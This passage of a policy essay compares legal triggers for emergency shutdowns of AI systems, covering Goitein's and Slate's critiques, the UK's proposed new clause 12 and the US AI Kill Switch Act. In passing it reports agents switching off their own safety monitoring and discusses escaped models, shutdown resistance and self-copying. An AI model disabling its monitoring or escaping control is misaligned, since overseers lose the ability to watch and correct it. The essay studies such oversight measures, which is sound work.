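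Recent American practice gives some reason for this worry. Goitein describes emergencies as sudden, unexpected crises, and emergency powers as a stopgap until the crisis passes or Congress has time to act. Before 2019, presidents had declared only five emergencies under the National Emergencies Act that did not rely on IEEPA, and all five followed sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. That year, President Donald Trump declared one to pay for a border wall after Congress refused the money. "I didn't need to do this," he said. "But I'd rather do it much faster." In 2022, President Joe Biden tried to use an emergency power to forgive student debt after Congress failed to legislate, and the Supreme Court stopped him. Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with Biden's 11 in four years.

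A president who wanted to avoid Congress could find a forecast about AI very useful, since it would be frightening and hard to disprove. But most of Goitein's examples did not depend on forecasts. Trump claimed that the border "invasion" and the energy shortage already existed, and the National Emergencies Act contains no definition that could have ruled them out. A rule against acting on forecasts would not have prevented those declarations. They are stronger evidence that a statute needs to define an emergency than that the definition should exclude future harm.

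One of the examples involved a forecast. Trump's 2025 order sending the National Guard to Los Angeles also covered any place where a protest against a federal function was likely to occur, whether or not it involved violence. The law he relied on applies when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws", which on its face describes a present inability. The strict wording did not prevent an anticipatory order, but it gave challengers a legal argument. When Goitein wrote, a federal judge had blocked a similar deployment to Portland.

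Taken literally, Goitein's word "unexpected" would exclude an anticipated AI catastrophe, much as Jacob Rees-Mogg's argument would. But Goitein justifies emergency powers on the ground that legislatures cannot always act in time. That reason applies to a sudden finding about one model, though not to a forecast for the next decade.

### When prevention removes the proof

Slate (2023) argues in *Crisis Government’s Legitimacy Paradox* that older theories of crisis government deal almost entirely with threats that are imminent or already present. Under these theories, a government is excused for breaking normal rules if people approve afterwards, having seen the threat it stopped. But if a government acts on a forecast and prevents the disaster, nobody sees the emergency that was supposed to justify its actions. Slate proposes an alternative theory that would let governments act legitimately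 on foresight, drawing on a discussion in the Talmud of how to prevent a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

Suppose that over several years ministers receive 50 warnings, each with a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people, and each time they take a step that prevents it. On average they will have prevented one catastrophe and saved 100,000 lives. But the public will have seen 50 emergencies in which nothing happened, and nobody will be able to tell which of them, if any, would have ended in catastrophe.

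Fifty short interventions might well be worth that many lives. But a government that had made up all 50 warnings would have the same record, and it could claim that its actions had prevented disaster. Slate's paradox therefore makes early action hard to justify to voters and abuse hard to detect. The year 2000 computer problem left a similar doubt, even without emergency powers.

The paradox is more of a political problem than a legal one, since British emergency regulations can be lawful even if the disaster never happens. Parliament also votes on them within days, usually before anyone can know whether the forecast was right, whereas older theories rely on retrospective approval. The problem would return if ministers wanted to replace the regulations after 30 days without a disaster.

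Testers can sometimes check a forecast of AI harm after a government has acted on it. A model that ministers have stopped still exists, so testers can find out whether it could have done what the ministers feared. Anthropic ran tests of this kind after the US government restricted Fable 5. Such tests would be much less useful after a pause on the whole field, because the feared models would not exist.

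### Agreement between parties as a safeguard

Another defence of emergency powers concerns measures that go beyond restoring normal life. Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, law professors at Berkeley, proposed a test for such "transformative" measures in the article *Emergency Powers for Good*. Schmidt and Kimbrell criticised it in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, and Chachko and Linos replied in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*.

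Under the test, courts in stable democracies would ask whether a measure had broad support across parties and institutions, and whether it disproportionately burdened vulnerable groups, even indirectly. The measure would also need a time limit. The first two requirements replace proportionality, which a transformative measure cannot meet because it does more than deal with the crisis. Of the three American measures that Chachko and Linos examined, President George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passed, while Trump's border wall and Biden's student debt plan failed.

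Chachko and Linos were not writing about AI, and their test still requires a severe crisis, so it does not by itself justify acting on a forecast. It could, however, reduce the danger Goitein describes, because a president could not easily use a forecast to get around Congress if the measure needed support from the other party's leaders. The test would apply to a lasting ban on training larger models, but not to a three-week hold on one model, which would change too little to need it.

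Schmidt and Kimbrell, who work on limiting emergency powers at the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, thought that agreement in a crisis was often a "mirage", because frightened people support measures they would otherwise distrust and opponents keep quiet for fear of seeming disloyal. They also thought the test for broad support was too loose. Chachko and Linos had counted a rescue of the carmakers as broadly supported, even though the Senate had voted it down and many Republicans opposed it. Schmidt and Kimbrell thought the proper way to show agreement was to pass a law, which is difficult by constitutional design.

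Chachko and Linos answered that the protection for vulnerable groups would restrain agreement produced by fear, and that time limits would stop such agreement from becoming permanent. The first answer is weak for AI, because an order closing every large data centre might burden all groups equally and still rest on a bad forecast. Politicians' agreement is also not technical evidence, so it could not replace the evidence Perez wants the law to specify.

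Schmidt and Kimbrell's point about legislation is hard to answer when the danger is years away, since parties that agree about the danger have time to pass a law. It is less convincing when a model's weights may leak tomorrow. In that case, the leaders of both parties could read a secret test report in an afternoon, and requiring them to agree would be a useful extra check, provided the government also had to show that the danger was real.

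### New clause 12 in Britain

People drafting powers specifically for AI have had to decide how far ahead of an expected harm a government could act. Sobel, in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed new clause 12 to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. To use the powers, a minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that there "is a security or operational compromise" of at least one relevant computer system, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing, for example, large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

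Under new clause 12, the catastrophe could be in the future, but the compromise had to exist already. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is wider on this point, because an emergency need only be about to occur. But new clause 12 covered significant damage to national security from any AI-related compromise, including a malfunction, whereas the national security part of the Act covers only war and terrorism.

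The clause would not have given the minister power to stop the development of a model, because developing a model does not compromise anybody's computer system. Some supporters described the clause as if it reached further. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI said it would also help if superintelligent AI "is being developed on UK soil".

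*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) quotes Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed a version in the House of Lords, as wanting to halt a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". He was partly right, because a minister could act before the system reached the power grid, but only if it had already broken into something else covered by the bill, such as a small IT supplier.

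The Commons version also might not have covered a stolen model that a gang ran for itself, even after an attack on a hospital. It applied to AI systems "used or deployed by a data centre", which it defined as systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. The Lords version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), largely closed this gap by covering a compromise caused by any AI system "operating from data centres".

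Neither version would clearly cover an escaped model that had paid for its servers and attacked nobody. If the model had instead broken into a regulated data centre, that would be a compromise, and coverage would depend on whether the compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

Changing "there is" to "there is, or is about to be" would have brought the clause much closer to the 2004 Act. The clause already used similar wording elsewhere: ministers could receive powers to act where a data centre "may be about to" commit the offence of ignoring its safety requirements, such as a duty to install shutdown equipment. Ministers would also have had to report every six months on potential causes of an AI emergency, including the development of systems that could escape human oversight, but they could not have ordered a shutdown because of these future dangers.

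There is a good argument for that choice. A compromise is a fact that engineers can investigate and a High Court judge can review, so a minister would find it harder to use the power on the basis of a general fear of AI. The drawback is that if thieves copied a model's weights from a company outside the bill's scope, the minister might have to wait until they attacked somebody before using the power.

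The Commons debated new clause 12 on 16 June 2026 but did not vote on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that three other amendments were voted down and the bill then passed without a division. In September, the Cabinet Office rejected the idea of a kill switch. A spokesperson said that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The BBC thought this opposition made the proposal unlikely to become law. The bill was still awaiting a major vote in mid-November, according to Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026).

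The Cabinet Office questioned whether a shutdown would work, so its objection would apply equally to a clause with a wider trigger. The objection has some force if the model is running abroad, but less if it is attacking British hospitals from a data centre in Slough.

### Early action elsewhere in the same bill

The government was willing to act early with narrower powers. In August 2026 it proposed letting ministers ban particular technology suppliers from critical sectors. The cybersecurity minister, Liz Lloyd, said the powers "mean we can act before a threat materialises" (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Banning a supplier can be expensive, but it is much less drastic than most emergency regulations.

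In October the government also proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents occur, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a new government clause that month as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. Inspection powers would give ministers better evidence for deciding whether an emergency existed, though they do not settle how to define one.

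Baroness Kidron proposed a rule based on what a model could do. AI services covered by the bill would have to show that they were "not capable" of crossing certain red lines, such as resisting shutdown, copying themselves dangerously or helping hostile groups to develop biological weapons. AISI would have to approve each service before anyone could offer it in Britain. The rule would catch many dangerous capabilities early without an emergency declaration. It would not stop a company from keeping a dangerous model on its own servers. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also difficult, since a better test may later reveal it.

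Baroness Neville-Jones, by contrast, proposed narrowing the bill's definition of a cyber "incident" from events "capable of having" an adverse effect to those "likely to have" one. The definition concerns ordinary cyber regulation, not emergency powers, but drafters face the same choice with AI. Almost any flaw is capable of causing harm, while a likelihood test may exclude a flaw until attackers begin to use it.

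### Two American proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, used the wider trigger. According to Stan, the homeland security secretary could order the shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm", after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. On that account, the secretary would not have to wait for an attack or show that one was likely.

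This capability trigger would cover the secure model from the earlier test cases, but it would also leave the secretary a great deal of discretion. Several public models may be capable of catastrophic harm in the wrong hands, and that capability would remain after 30 days. The word "capable" also sets no minimum probability, so it could cover a danger far below the kind of probability floor discussed earlier. Klaassen and Frazier complain that it remains unclear when a shutdown would be justified, and a capability trigger alone does little to clarify that.

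A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was much stricter. The government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The court's decision would depend largely on whether "imminent" described the risk or the catastrophe. In the earlier example of a break-in, a judge might grant the order if the word described the risk, but would probably refuse it if the word described the catastrophe.

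Under most emergency statutes, ministers act first and judges review the decision later. Requiring ministers to persuade a court beforehand would protect companies from action based on weak forecasts. It would help less with a leak that took an afternoon, unless the judge could hear the case within hours.

### What the triggers would catch

The table compares how the triggers would treat the three kinds of warning. It does not cover whether the government would need the power or what the power would allow. The entries for the two American proposals are more tentative because they are based on press descriptions.

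| Trigger | Capability finding | Concerning behaviour | Developer warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Not alone, but possibly with a theft or planned release | Possibly, if it threatens serious damage | Not alone |
| New clause 12 | No | Only if a relevant system is already compromised and the risk is catastrophic | Only as evidence of an existing compromise |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, if the possible harm is catastrophic | Only if the system is capable of catastrophic harm | Only as evidence about a particular system |
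| Anthropic's draft | Only with evidence that the risk is imminent | Possibly, if it shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Only if specific and well supported |

Because of its capability trigger, the Kill Switch Act would not apply if a model too weak to cause a catastrophe repeatedly switched off its own safety monitoring, as OpenAI's agents did in October. Yet that behaviour might be an important warning about the next model. New clause 12 could treat the loss of monitoring at a regulated company as a compromise, but it would still require a catastrophic risk.

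The joint warning from the six company heads would not be enough to meet any of the four triggers, because even the widest must apply to a particular system.

Legislators could set different triggers for different measures. They could allow a release to be delayed for a few weeks because of a finding about the model's capabilities, but require an existing or approaching attack before ministers could shut a data centre that hospitals rely on. If the power to delay a release were an ordinary one, officials could act on a forecast without having to call the situation an emergency, which would answer much of Frazier's concern.
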